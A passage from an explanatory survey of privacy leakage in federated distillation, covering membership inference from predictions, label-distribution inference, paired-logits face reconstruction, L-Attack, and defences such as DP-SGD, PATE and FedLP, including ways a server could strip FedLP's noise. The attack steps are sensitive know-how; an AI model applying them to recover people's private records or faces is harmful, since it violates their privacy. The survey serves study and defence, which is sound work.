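A server that keeps to an agreed dataset can use these two attacks only on records that are already in it. A client's records could be there without any manipulation if, for example, Hospital A had contributed some of its X-rays to the public collection years earlier. Label distribution inference requires no added records, only a suitable choice of public images, so it fits an honest-but-curious server much better.

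### Inferring membership from predictions on other images

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed that an attacker can sometimes tell that a record was in a model's training data without seeing the model's prediction for it. They studied ordinary distillation from a teacher trained on private data. The teacher's predictions are the same kind of information that a client sends the server in prediction sharing.

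In the main example, the private record is a photograph of a red parrot with the label "bird". The attack used predictions on ten other images to determine, with 73% accuracy, whether the parrot had been in the training data. Only two of the ten were birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and a model trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

The attack adapts LiRA to many images at once:

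1. Train thousands of shadow models, which imitate the target model's training, on similar data. Some include the parrot and some don't.
2. Run them all on the public images. For each image, record the logit for "bird", the class of the suspected record, instead of the logit for the image's own class.
3. Keep the images on which the two groups of models differ most, such as the best ten.
4. For each of these images $i$, fit one bell curve to the logits $z_i$ of the models with the parrot and another to the rest. Then multiply the likelihood ratios for the target model:

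$$\Lambda = \prod_i \frac{p_i^{\text{in}}(z_i)}{p_i^{\text{out}}(z_i)}$$

If each of ten logits were 1.5 times as likely with the parrot as without it, the product would be $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. But related images provide some of the same evidence, so the product can overstate how certain the attacker should be. Without steps 2 and 3, which record the suspected record's class and filter the images, the attack did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.

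On average, this indirect attack found far fewer members than direct queries would. Its true positive rate on CIFAR-10 was about 0.1% at a false positive rate of 0.01%. But some records, usually those that were most vulnerable to begin with, remained nearly as exposed as under direct queries. The risk was higher when the public images included near-duplicates of private records, so hospitals that share a public archive should remove images that closely resemble their own.

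Raising the distillation temperature before sending predictions doesn't protect them from the server, which can undo the scaling by multiplying the logits by the temperature. An attacker can also learn more by training a copy of the model on its predictions. Jagielski and colleagues found it easier to infer membership from such a student than from the predictions themselves, even though the student learned about the teacher's data only through those predictions. A server with a copy of Hospital A's model could likewise use it to infer which records the hospital trained on.

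This attack is the closest to one that a server could run while strictly following the protocol, because it needs no added records. It is also much more demanding, since the attacker used 4,000 shadow models and training data similar to the target's. Shi and colleagues assume that a server lacks such data. Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments took less than a week on one graphics processor, but they used a small network that trains in under 15 seconds. The experiments did not include a federation, where the target model also learns from its partners and sends new predictions in every round. Those rounds could give the server more evidence, but learning from the consensus would reduce the overfitting that the attack depends on.

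### What other clients can infer

A fellow client in FedMD can learn less about another client's training data than the server can, because it sees only the consensus and doesn't choose the public images. Suppose one of ten clients has trained on a record in the public dataset and gives the record's correct class a probability of 0.97, while the other nine give it 0.70. The average is 0.727, which is barely above 0.70 and doesn't show which client raised it.

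Researchers have nevertheless reported attacks by clients. In FD-Leaks, as Shi and colleagues summarise it, a malicious client uses its own model as the reference. The client knows which records that model trained on, so it can train a classifier to distinguish predictions on those records from predictions on others, then apply it to other clients' predictions. FD-Leaks reached a balanced accuracy of up to 75% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 50%. A similar attack, MIA-FedDL, reached 67.0% but required separate data similar to the victim's. Shi and colleagues doubt that such attacks work well when clients' data differ, because a client's own model is then a poor substitute for another client's.

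*GradDiff* (Wang, Wu and Guan, 2024) presents an attack that either the server or a client can carry out by comparing gradients. In an active version, GradDrift, the attacker modifies the target model during training to extract more information. Shi and colleagues cite GradDiff accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 67.06% under FedGen and 79.07% under FedDistill. FedGen's clients also send their models, so the 67.06% figure does not apply to a client that sends only predictions.

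These accuracies are a poor guide to how many individuals an attacker could confidently identify. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, co-op LiRA had a balanced accuracy of 74.07% but a true positive rate of 22.15% on CIFAR-10 under FedMD. On Purchase under DS-FL, its balanced accuracy was 66.46% and its true positive rate only 4.08%.

### Does weight sharing leak more?

Weight sharing gives an attacker more to examine. The server can calculate each model's gradients and hidden-layer outputs for any record. The other clients also have more to examine because, as *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) points out, they receive successive versions of the shared model and can study how it changes.

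Shao and colleagues compared sharing predictions with sharing weights. Ten clients with skewed CIFAR-10 data trained the same small network, and a server tried to distinguish 5,000 examples used in training from 5,000 that were not. The server trained its attack on examples whose membership it already knew. When clients shared weights, it could also use gradients and hidden-layer outputs.

| Method | What clients send | Test accuracy | Accuracy of membership inference |
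|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Weights | 66.81% | 65.50% |
| FedPAQ | Weight changes rounded to 4 bits | 58.82% | 57.13% |
| FedMD | Predictions | 47.51% | 51.75% |
| FedED | Predictions, which also train a server model | 43.35% | 50.80% |

By this measure, prediction sharing leaked almost nothing, but its models were much less accurate, so the comparison doesn't show which approach leaks less at a given accuracy. When the clients randomly cropped their training images, FedAvg's test accuracy rose to 73.15% and membership inference fell to 53.45%, only 3 points above FedMD with the same cropping. A stronger attack than the one used here, distillation-based LiRA, reached a balanced accuracy of 59.38% against FedMD on similarly skewed CIFAR-10 data.

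*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger attack on weight sharing, which found far more of the training records. Like co-op LiRA, it uses other clients as references, but it compares weight updates instead of predictions. For each suspected record, the server measures how closely a client's update points in the direction that would reduce the error on that record. It compares the result with the same measurement for the other clients and averages over all the rounds. With ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-100 images, the attack found 68.74% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Shi and colleagues report at most 19.42% at that false positive rate, for DS-FL on CIFAR-10. The datasets differ, and FedMIA used 300 rounds where Shi and colleagues used one, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

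Sharing predictions may reveal about as much about a client's label distribution as sharing weights does. Shi and colleagues cite a divergence of 0.01 for an attack on weight sharing with CIFAR-10, and their own attack on DS-FL reached the same figure when the clients' data were nearly balanced.

A server with Hospital A's weights can test any number of patients' records without the hospital noticing, even years after the federation has ended. A server that receives only predictions has to send a suspected record to the hospital, which could notice the test, or rely on the much weaker evidence in the hospital's predictions on other images.

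## Can private images be reconstructed from predictions on public ones?

In a reconstruction attack, also called model inversion, the attacker tries to produce a private record, whereas membership inference tests one the attacker already has. Sharing predictions makes reconstruction difficult because the server receives only predictions on public images and nothing that a client calculated directly from a private one. Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, nevertheless used such predictions to recover likenesses of people in clients' private photographs.

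The attack targeted face-recognition models, in which each class is one person. Suppose a client trained its model on unmasked photographs of Anna, Ben and Clara. The public dataset contains unmasked photographs of strangers and photographs of Anna, Ben and Clara wearing masks. The server tries to reconstruct Anna's unmasked face.

### Turning predictions back into images

The attack, paired-logits inversion, has five steps:

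1. The server trains its own model on the public dataset, including the masked pictures.
2. In each round, it collects a client's logits for the public images and runs its own model on the same images. It converts both sets of logits to probabilities, usually at a temperature of 3.
3. It trains an inversion network, which takes the two lists of probabilities for a stranger's photograph and tries to redraw the photograph.
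4. It works out which pair of lists an unmasked photograph of Anna would produce.
5. It feeds that pair into the inversion network, which draws a face.

If $p_i^0$ and $p_i^k$ are the server's and the client's probabilities for public photograph $x_i$, step 3 looks for the inversion network $G$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert G(p_i^0, p_i^k) - x_i \rVert$$

The server has everything it needs for this step and can follow the protocol throughout.

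The inversion network never trains on a picture of Anna, so it presumably learns about her face from the small probabilities that the client's model assigns to "Anna" on photographs of strangers who look a little like her.

### The confidence gap

Step 4 relies on a difference in confidence between the two models. The client's model has trained on Anna's unmasked face and classifies it with high confidence. The server's model has trained only on masked images of Anna, so it is less confident on the unmasked face. Takahashi and colleagues measured the entropy of both models' predictions and found that the client's model was consistently more confident on private images.

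They turned this into a score for how well a pair of predictions fits a private image of person $j$:

$$Q = p_j^k + p_j^0 + \alpha H(p^0)$$

The first two terms reward predictions that name the right person. The third, the entropy of the server's prediction, rewards uncertainty in the server's model, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. With $\alpha = 5$, the value in the experiments, the scores might look like this (the lists give the probabilities of Anna, Ben and Clara, and leave out the strangers):

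| | Client's model | Server's model | $Q$ for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna with a mask (public) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 3.77 |
| Anna without a mask (private) | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | 6.76 |
| Pair with the highest score | (1, 0, 0) | (0.379, 0.310, 0.310) | 6.85 |

The server can calculate the last row without any private data. The client's part of the score is highest when the client's model gives Anna a probability of 1. For the server's part, shifting a little probability from another person $u$ to $j$ must no longer change the score. This happens when $\alpha(\ln p_j^0 - \ln p_u^0) = 1$, so the server's model should consider $j$ exactly $e^{1/\alpha}$ times as likely as anyone else. With $J$ people in total, Takahashi and colleagues obtain

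$$\hat p_j^k = 1, \qquad \hat p_j^0 = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{J-1+e^{1/\alpha}}, \qquad \hat p_u^0 = \frac{1}{J-1+e^{1/\alpha}}$$

With 1,000 people and $\alpha = 5$, the server's probability is 0.00122 for the target and 0.00100 for each other person. The attack therefore uses the inversion network to generate a face that the client's model identifies with certainty and the server's model can hardly identify.

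This pair depends only on the target's class, the number of classes and $\alpha$, so it is the same for every photograph of Anna. The network therefore generates one typical picture of her for each client the server attacks. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not reproduce individual training photographs.

With several clients, the server may not know which one has photographs of Anna. It reconstructs a candidate face from each client's predictions and picks one that differs from the others without being too noisy. Predictions from clients without photographs of her tend to produce similar faces, so the choice also suggests which client has her photographs.

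### Results on three sets of faces

Takahashi and colleagues tested the attack on 200 private identities in each of three datasets:

- In Masked LFW, the public pictures of the targets show them wearing masks that software added.
- In Large-Age-Gap (LAG), the public pictures show the targets when they were young, and the private ones show them as adults.
- In FaceScrub, the public pictures of the targets are blurred.

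The first two datasets had 800 other people whose pictures were all public, and FaceScrub had 330.

The researchers judged reconstructions by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. A reconstruction succeeds if it is more similar to the average of the target's private photographs than to the average of any other person's private photographs or of anyone's public pictures, including the target's. For example, a reconstruction of Anna with an SSIM of 0.40 to her private average would fail if it scored 0.42 against the average of her masked public pictures. Choosing one of the 200 private identities at random would be right 0.5% of the time.

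The table shows the share of the 200 people for whom the attack succeeded. The figures in brackets are for TBI, an earlier inversion method that doesn't use pairs of predictions.

| Dataset | Clients | FedMD | DS-FL | FedGEMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked LFW | 1 | 99.5% (2.0%) | 99.5% (73.5%) | 91.0% (2.5%) |
| Masked LFW | 10 | 79.0% (10.0%) | 15.5% (17.5%) | 71.5% (9.5%) |
| LAG | 1 | 60.0% (16.5%) | 71.0% (70.0%) | 17.0% (0.5%) |
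| LAG | 10 | 63.5% (0.0%) | 15.0% (6.5%) | 26.5% (0.0%) |
| FaceScrub | 1 | 94.0% (92.5%) | 91.5% (87.0%) | 29.0% (1.0%) |
| FaceScrub | 10 | 74.5% (7.0%) | 62.5% (2.0%) | 20.0% (0.5%) |

Paired-logits inversion did better than TBI in 17 of the 18 tests, and TBI rarely worked with ten clients. TBI's reconstructions tended to resemble the public photographs of the targets, which showed them masked or younger. FedGEMS usually leaked less than FedMD. Takahashi and colleagues suggest this is because FedGEMS clients keep training on the public labels, so their predictions carry less information about the private photographs.

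A reconstruction can count as a success without being a good photograph. In the FedMD test on LAG with ten clients, 63.5% of the reconstructions succeeded, although their SSIM to the private averages was only 0.357. Takahashi and colleagues did not test whether people or a separate face-recognition system could identify anyone from the reconstructions.

Raising the temperature made the reconstructed faces more distinctive but noisier. On Masked LFW with FedMD and ten clients, raising it from 0.3 to 3 increased the success rate from 4.5% to 79.0% and lowered the SSIM from 0.745 to 0.476. This fits the idea that the small probabilities, which a higher temperature enlarges, contain the information about a target.

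The models were also very simple. The server and all the clients used the same network, with a single convolutional layer, on images of 64 × 64 pixels. The attack doesn't require the server to know a client's architecture, but these tests don't show how well it would work when the architectures differ or the networks are deep.

### How much comes from the public pictures?

The server can improve its reconstructions with a guess based on the public pictures alone. For the labelled datasets, Takahashi and colleagues made this guess by training image-translation networks to remove masks, age faces or sharpen blurred pictures. They penalised the inversion network when its output differed from the guess. DS-FL's public images have no labels, so there the guess was the average of the ordinary faces in the public data.

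These are the success rates for FedMD with ten clients, with the SSIM to the private averages in brackets:

| Weight of the guess | Masked LFW | LAG | FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5% (0.445) | 65.5% (0.354) | 70.0% (0.532) |
| 0.03 (used above) | 79.0% (0.476) | 63.5% (0.357) | 74.5% (0.560) |
| 0.3 | 96.5% (0.623) | 21.5% (0.397) | 70.5% (0.648) |
| 1 | 100.0% (0.769) | 2.0% (0.405) | 65.5% (0.744) |
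| The guess itself | Not reported (0.923) | Not reported (0.483) | Not reported (0.860) |

On all three datasets, the guess was more similar to the private photographs than any of these reconstructions, although it used none of the clients' predictions. The 100% on Masked LFW is therefore weak evidence of what the predictions leak, since the server could already infer most of each face from the masked picture. On LAG, the guess made the results worse, probably because it still looked too much like the younger face.

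The first row is the best evidence of a leak from the predictions, because the attack succeeded for 65.5% to 76.5% of the targets without any guess. But the clients and the server had trained on the masked, younger or blurred pictures, and Takahashi and colleagues did not test public data that left the targets out entirely.

When the inversion network received only the client's probabilities, the attack succeeded for 71.5% of the targets on Masked LFW, 57.0% on LAG and 55.5% on FaceScrub. Adding the server's probabilities, which let the network use the confidence gap, raised these figures by 5 to 14.5 percentage points. The client's predictions alone therefore account for most of the successes.

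In another test, the number of private identities rose to 500, which left fewer people in the public data. Success fell by 1.9 points on FaceScrub, 5.6 on Masked LFW and 16.1 on LAG. A smaller public dataset may help protect clients, but this test also changed the number of targets.

### Comparison with gradients

Takahashi and colleagues also attacked FedAvg with gradient inversion, again with ten clients. Without any public pictures, it succeeded for 85.5% of the people in Masked LFW, 98.5% in LAG and 95% in FaceScrub. Paired-logits inversion without the guess did worse on all three datasets. But the gradient attack required knowing how many people each client's data covered, and it too was tested only on small networks. Valadi and colleagues judged gradient inversion unlikely to succeed against modern ones.

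A short calculation shows why gradients reveal more. If the last layer of a network receives the numbers $z$, the gradient for each row $A_i$ of its weights equals $z$ times the gradient for the matching bias $b_i$. Anyone who has both can divide one by the other:

$$z^\top = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i} \Big/ \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}$$

If the weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.4 and the bias gradient is 0.2, then $z$ is (0.5, 2). The network calculates its prediction from $z$, so the prediction cannot contain more information about the image than the gradients do. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers $z$ exactly only when the gradients come from a single image, because averaging over many images mixes their values. The comparison also understates the difference in practice, because it uses a gradient and a prediction for the same private image, and a FedMD server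 doesn't receive predictions on private images.

### Reconstruction without public pictures of the target

*Privacy Leakage from Logits Attack and Its Defense in Federated Distillation* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents L-Attack, which removes the need for other pictures of the target class. The server trains a generator to produce images that the target client's model assigns to a chosen class.

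To improve an image, the server needs to know how each pixel affects the client's prediction, which it would normally calculate from the model's weights. It instead adds the generated image $x$ to the public dataset, together with $m$ slightly altered copies, and compares the client's predictions on them. If $f$ measures the error for the chosen class and $d$ is the number of values in the image, the estimated gradient is

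$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{f(x+\varepsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, meaning a random pattern of changes to the pixels, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. If a pattern lowers the error, the server adjusts the generator to produce more of it. Xiao and colleagues used between 5 and 20 directions. For a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, 20 directions give only a rough estimate of how the 784 pixels affect the error, and they already require 21 predictions per generated image.

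The attack produced recognisable digits and items of clothing even though the public data contained none of the target client's classes. In a test on CelebA faces, the server had no real public images and used dummy ones. Xiao and colleagues compared features extracted from the generated and private images by a standard image network, and found a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Random noise scored between −0.62 and −0.33.

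However, noise is an easy baseline. A picture of a different digit or another person's face might also have scored well, and the researchers did not report a success rate like that of Takahashi and colleagues. Each client's model in the CelebA test had only two classes, so the test doesn't show that the server could draw many different people. Xiao and colleagues concede that fully imitating the private data is difficult.

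They call the server semi-honest, but it adds its own images to the public dataset, as in the membership tests by Shi and colleagues. In attacking rounds, it also sends the target client's logits back to that client instead of the consensus. The client could detect this by comparing what it sent with what it received.

Some schemes would make the added images look normal. In *Data-Free Black-Box Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimation* (2025), the server routinely sends clients generated images with slightly altered copies and trains a generator on the combined predictions, so clients could not treat generated images as a sign of an attack.

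### What could a server reconstruct from a hospital's predictions?

A typical picture of a class is sensitive when the class is a person, as in a system that recognises employees' faces. Hospital A's model has three classes, none of them a person. Paired-logits inversion would therefore produce three images from it, however many X-rays the hospital holds, and a typical tuberculosis X-ray looks much like one in a textbook.

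The inversion network would also receive less information. A pair of predictions over 1,000 classes contains 1,998 independent numbers, because each list must add up to 1, while a pair over three classes contains only four. And if the public dataset includes ordinary X-rays of tuberculosis, the server's model may be almost as confident as the hospital's, so the confidence gap would be small.

The risk returns when a class contains very few patients. If Hospital A had only one patient with a rare disease and gave that disease its own class, a typical image of the class would be an image of that patient. No one has shown that the attack works in this situation. Takahashi and colleagues chose the people with the most photographs in Masked LFW and LAG. Shi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the inferred class shares and membership to generate imitations of private data, but they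 did not try to reconstruct any, and none of the classes in their datasets were people.

Recovering an exact image seems hard even from outputs more detailed than predictions. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) tested a reconstruction attack on CIFAR-10 that used embeddings or hidden-layer outputs of the target images themselves. The reconstructions had a structural similarity (SSIM) below 0.17, and some looked like noise. A stronger attack might do better, but a server in prediction sharing has much less information, since it receives only predictions on public images.

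Predictions can still carry facts about individual records. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes teacher networks that memorised the label of every record in a dataset. Students trained on the teachers' soft labels for some records also learned something about the memorised labels of the rest. Similarly, a server that already has a patient's X-ray might learn the recorded diagnosis from a copy of the hospital's model, without reconstructing any image.

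## Which defences reduce the leakage, and what do they cost?

A hospital that shares predictions may want to protect both its patients' records and its model's behaviour, which need different defences. Differential privacy, the best-known defence, limits what an observer can learn about any one record but does not stop anyone from copying the model. Hospital A trained its model on 6,000 X-rays, and the model would diagnose new patients almost equally well if any one X-ray were left out. A server could therefore build an accurate copy while learning very little about each patient.

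### What differential privacy guarantees

A differentially private procedure adds randomness so that its output would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, give the usual definition. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, a procedure $M$ must satisfy, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

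The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), sets how strict the protection is, and a smaller budget means stricter protection. $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the protection fails and should be far below one divided by the number of records.

The definition limits every membership inference attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let $S$ contain the outputs that would lead an attacker to conclude that a patient's record was in the training data. The left side is then the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and the right side contains its false positive rate (FPR):

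$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

At a false positive rate of 1% and with a negligible $\delta$, the attacker can find at most 2.7% of the members if epsilon is 1, 7.4% if it is 2 and 55% if it is 4. When epsilon is above about 4.6, this limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the attacker. The guarantee applies to individual records, so a patient with five X-rays in the dataset has weaker protection than a patient with one.

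### Training the model privately

The most common way to get this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes how a client trains on its private records. For each record in a batch, the client computes a separate gradient and shortens it if it is longer than a limit $C$. With $C = 10$, a gradient of (30, 40), which has a length of 50, becomes (6, 8). The client adds up the shortened gradients $\tilde g_i$ of the $B$ records, adds random noise and updates the weights:

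$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \tilde g_i + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The limit caps each record's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ and the number of training steps determine epsilon.

The client can then predict on any number of public images without using more of its privacy budget, because no calculation on a private output can weaken the guarantee. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) proves this for language models that answer a fixed set of public prompts. Private training in a later round does use more of the budget. The guarantee covers only models that clients trained privately from the start, so Hospital A would have to retrain its existing model.

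Shi and colleagues tested DP-SGD in DS-FL with ten clients and nearly balanced CIFAR-10 data. They attacked in the second round, using the other clients' models as references for membership inference:

| Noise multiplier | Epsilon | Clients' accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives | Divergence of the estimated class mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 59.09% | 15.76% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.68% | 2.86% | 0.07 |
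| 0.3 | Over 5,000 | 41.29% | 2.11% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.53% | 1.54% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34% | 1.29% | 0.10 |

At the highest noise level, the attack did little better than guessing, but the clients' accuracy was also only 21.34%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Even at the lowest noise level, the clients were less accurate than similar clients that trained alone without noise, which reached 54.59%.

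An epsilon of 231 gives no practical guarantee, since $e^{231}$ is about $10^{100}$. The noise evidently defeated this attack, perhaps by reducing overfitting, but the privacy bound doesn't rule out a stronger one. The first step is the most attractive in the table, because it cut detection from 15.76% to 2.86% while lowering accuracy by about 10 points. It too protects only against the attack that Shi and colleagues tried.

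Much of the accuracy loss occurs because the model is large relative to the data. Each client had about 4,000 images and a ResNet-18, whose 11.1 million weights each receive their own noise. With $\sigma = 1$ and $C = 10$, the noise added in one step has a typical length of about 33,000, while the summed gradients of 100 records have a length of at most 1,000. Noise partly cancels out over many steps, but a client with little data can take few steps before it exhausts a strict privacy budget. Shi and colleagues used the same clipping limit of 10 in all their experiments, and a lower limit might have reduced accuracy less if most gradients were shorter than 10.

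### Adding noise to the predictions

A client could instead train normally and add noise to its predictions, but it then has to account for every prediction it sends. Under basic composition, the simplest accounting rule, the epsilons add up. If Hospital A sends predictions for 5,000 images in each of 10 rounds, it makes 50,000 releases. At an epsilon of 0.01 each, the total epsilon is 500.

Basic composition assumes that every release gives away as much as it possibly can, always in the same direction. In fact the random noise sometimes misleads the attacker, so the total usually grows more slowly. One of the tighter methods that Capano and colleagues list, zero-concentrated differential privacy, turns $k$ releases with an epsilon of $\varepsilon_0$ each into

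$$\rho = \frac{k\,\varepsilon_0^2}{2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ at one in 100,000, the totals are:

| | One round (5,000 predictions) | Ten rounds (50,000 predictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 50 | 500 |
| Tighter accounting | 3.6 | 13.2 |

Better accounting makes the total epsilon far smaller, but each prediction still needs an enormous amount of noise. In the worst case, one record could change a model's prediction from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a change of 2 when summed across the classes. To get an epsilon of 0.01 for that prediction, the hospital would have to add noise with an average size of 2 / 0.01 = 200 to probabilities between 0 and 1, which would make the predictions useless for training.

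*Communication-Learning Co-Design for Differentially Private Over-the-Air Federated Distillation* (2025) analyses a scheme in which clients add noise to what they send over a radio channel. The required noise grows with the number of rounds, the number of classes and the strictness of the privacy requirement. More rounds therefore let clients learn from one another more often but make each message less informative.

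Noise reduces accuracy much less when a client adds it only to a few statistics that it sends once. In the method by Bilbeisi and colleagues, clients report how many training and validation images of each class they have. These counts don't change between rounds, and one record changes them by only 1. Adding noise with an average size of 1 to each count gives a privacy guarantee with an epsilon of 1, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 48.22% to 47.01%. The guarantee covers the counts but not the models that clients also exchange. It also doesn't hide what kinds of patients a hospital treats. A count of 600 tuberculosis cases might become 601, which hides whether any one patient is included but still shows that tuberculosis is common there.

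Formal privacy guarantees are rare in this field. Of the 51 studies that Freire and colleagues reviewed, only 4 used differential privacy. Those 4 had privacy budgets from 0.5 to 10 and did not consistently report $\delta$ or how they added up the privacy loss from repeated releases. About 30 of the 51 relied on the argument that the raw data never leave the client.

Many schemes add noise without calculating how much privacy it guarantees. Gong, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation*, round each client's logits and add random noise, but report no privacy budget. Their formula adds the noise once, after combining the logits, so it would not protect clients from a server that does the combining. Larger public datasets made the training less sensitive to noise because a student can average out random errors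 over many images, which also helps a server that is copying a model.

### Voting among many teachers

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) needs less noise because each record affects only one of several models. The owner of a dataset splits it into separate parts and trains one model, a teacher, on each. Every teacher votes for a class on each public image. The owner adds noise to the vote counts and, as *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (2022) explains, releases only the class with the highest noisy count.

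Each record belongs to one teacher's data, so it can change at most one vote, however strongly it affects that teacher. Suppose 250 teachers cast 180 votes for pneumonia, 50 for tuberculosis and 20 for neither. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count would change the winner only about 1% of the time. If there were only three hospitals and their votes split 2, 1 and 0, the same noise would leave the leading class with a 34% chance of winning, barely better than picking one of the three classes at random.

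Agreement among the teachers also reduces the privacy loss. When one class leads by 130 votes, removing a patient's record would almost never change the released label, so the label reveals very little about that patient. A more detailed accounting method therefore assigns such images a smaller privacy loss than images with close votes.

In a federation, each client could be a teacher, but whoever counts the votes sees them before adding the noise. If the server counts them, PATE protects the clients from people who receive the labels but not from the server. Encryption could hide the votes from the server, and CaPC, described below, uses it for this purpose.

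### One noise value for every image

Wan and colleagues showed that an honest-but-curious server could copy a client's model from its logits, and designed FedLP to defend against this. Before each upload, the client draws one number $Z$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then works out which class's logit to change by $Z$ to disrupt the copy's training the most.

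The client cannot see the server's copy, so it uses its own model from the previous round as a stand-in. For each class $j$, it adds $Z$ to that class's logit on all public images and measures how much this would change the stand-in's training gradients. If $G$ is the gradient, $p_i$ the logits for image $i$ and $e_j$ a list with a 1 for class $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the client chooses

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \sum_i \lVert G(p_i + Z e_j) - G(p_i)\rVert_2$$

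and sends $p_i + Z e_{j^*}$ for every image. Suppose Hospital A draws 1.5 and tuberculosis turns out to be the most disruptive class:

| X-ray | Original logits | Logits sent | Probability of tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pneumonia | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 3.5, 0) | 0.12 → 0.37 |
| Doubtful pneumonia | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 3.5, 0) | 0.26 → 0.61 |
| Healthy chest | (0, 1, 4) | (0, 2.5, 4) | 0.05 → 0.18 |

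Wan and colleagues prove three results. The first is that, for small $Z$, the change in the gradients is proportional to the size of $Z$, with a factor that depends on the class. The second compares FedLP with Gaussian noise of the same expected total size spread over all the logits. For small amounts of noise, changing the single most disruptive logit alters the gradients at least as much on average. The third limits the damage to the predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original probabilities $s(p)$ and the disturbed ones $s(p')$:

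$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(s(p)\,\Vert\,s(p')\big) \le \tfrac14 \lVert p - p'\rVert_2^2$$

On average, the divergence is at most $\sigma^2/4$. For the clear case of pneumonia, this limit is $1.5^2/4 = 0.56$, and the actual divergence is 0.17.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these results shows that the copy will be inaccurate or that the client's model will stay accurate. The third result applies equally to the server's copy, which trains on the same disturbed predictions, so noise too weak to mislead the partners may not mislead the server either.

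In the house-number experiments, holding the copy to an accuracy of about 61% cost the clients 12.11 points. Their own models therefore fell from 71.11% to about 59%, slightly below the copy. The next table compares this with the other defences that Wan and colleagues tested. The copies come from their AdaMSA attack:

| Defence | Characters: client | Characters: copy | House numbers: client | House numbers: copy |
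|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43% | 83.79% | 71.11% | 71.25% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.68% | 74.79% | 65.89% | 65.61% |
| Laplace noise | 75.65% | 75.53% | 65.22% | 67.64% |
| One exchange only | 68.23% | 67.18% | 63.41% | 62.49% |
| Unrelated public images | 82.97% | 82.68% | 53.57% | 53.78% |
| FedLP | Not listed | Not listed | About 59% | About 61% |

No defence made the copy clearly less accurate than the client's own model. In some tests, though, FedLP limited the copy's accuracy while reducing the clients' accuracy less than random noise did. When the copy was limited to 70% accuracy on the character data, clients lost about 8 percentage points less with FedLP than with Gaussian or Laplace noise.

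### Could the server remove the noise?

FedLP adds the same number to the same logit on every public image. Most classifiers calculate their logits from the last hidden layer's outputs as $W h(x) + b$, with one bias in $b$ for each class, so Hospital A sends

$$W h(x) + b + Z e_{j^*}$$

A model with the same weights as Hospital A's but a different bias for one class would produce these same logits. A copy trained on them could therefore learn everything correctly except that bias, and the server would only have to correct that one number.

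A server that knows about the defence has several ways to estimate it:

- If the public images have labels, it can try different corrections for each class and keep the one that makes the copy most accurate.
- If it knows roughly how common each class is among the public images, it can adjust the bias until the copy predicts the classes in those proportions.
- It can compare clients. If Hospital A's average logit for tuberculosis is 2.6 and the other hospitals' is 1.1, the offset may be about 1.5.
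- If the public images stay the same, it can compare rounds. The client draws a new $Z$ each time, which shifts one or two logits by the same amount on every image.

The comparison between hospitals is less reliable when their data differ, because a hospital with many tuberculosis patients would also have higher logits for the disease. The other methods don't have this problem. Correcting a bias can be very effective, as it was for Hinton and colleagues' student network, which had never trained on the digit 3.

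Wan and colleagues tested FedLP only against attackers that did not know about it. Their 61% is therefore the accuracy of a copy made without removing the offset, and a server that removed it might get a considerably more accurate copy. The client could draw a separate number for each image, but the server could then average out the noise across many images, as it can with ordinary random noise.

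### Sending coarser predictions

Rounding predictions, or sending only the most probable class (the top label), removes some of the information that attacks use. If training on a patient's X-ray raised Hospital A's probability of pneumonia from 0.70 to 0.97, the top label would be pneumonia both before and after, which would hide the increase that the likelihood ratio attack looks for. Sending only the top label also removes the small probabilities that paired-logits inversion, the attack on face-recognition models, uses to reconstruct a face.

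This protection is incomplete and has no guarantee. If Hospital A's model would have misdiagnosed the X-ray without training on it, training changes the top label, which may reveal that the patient's X-ray was in the training data. Label distribution inference can also still work, because a model trained mostly on pneumonia cases will wrongly label many other X-rays as pneumonia, and the server can count those labels.

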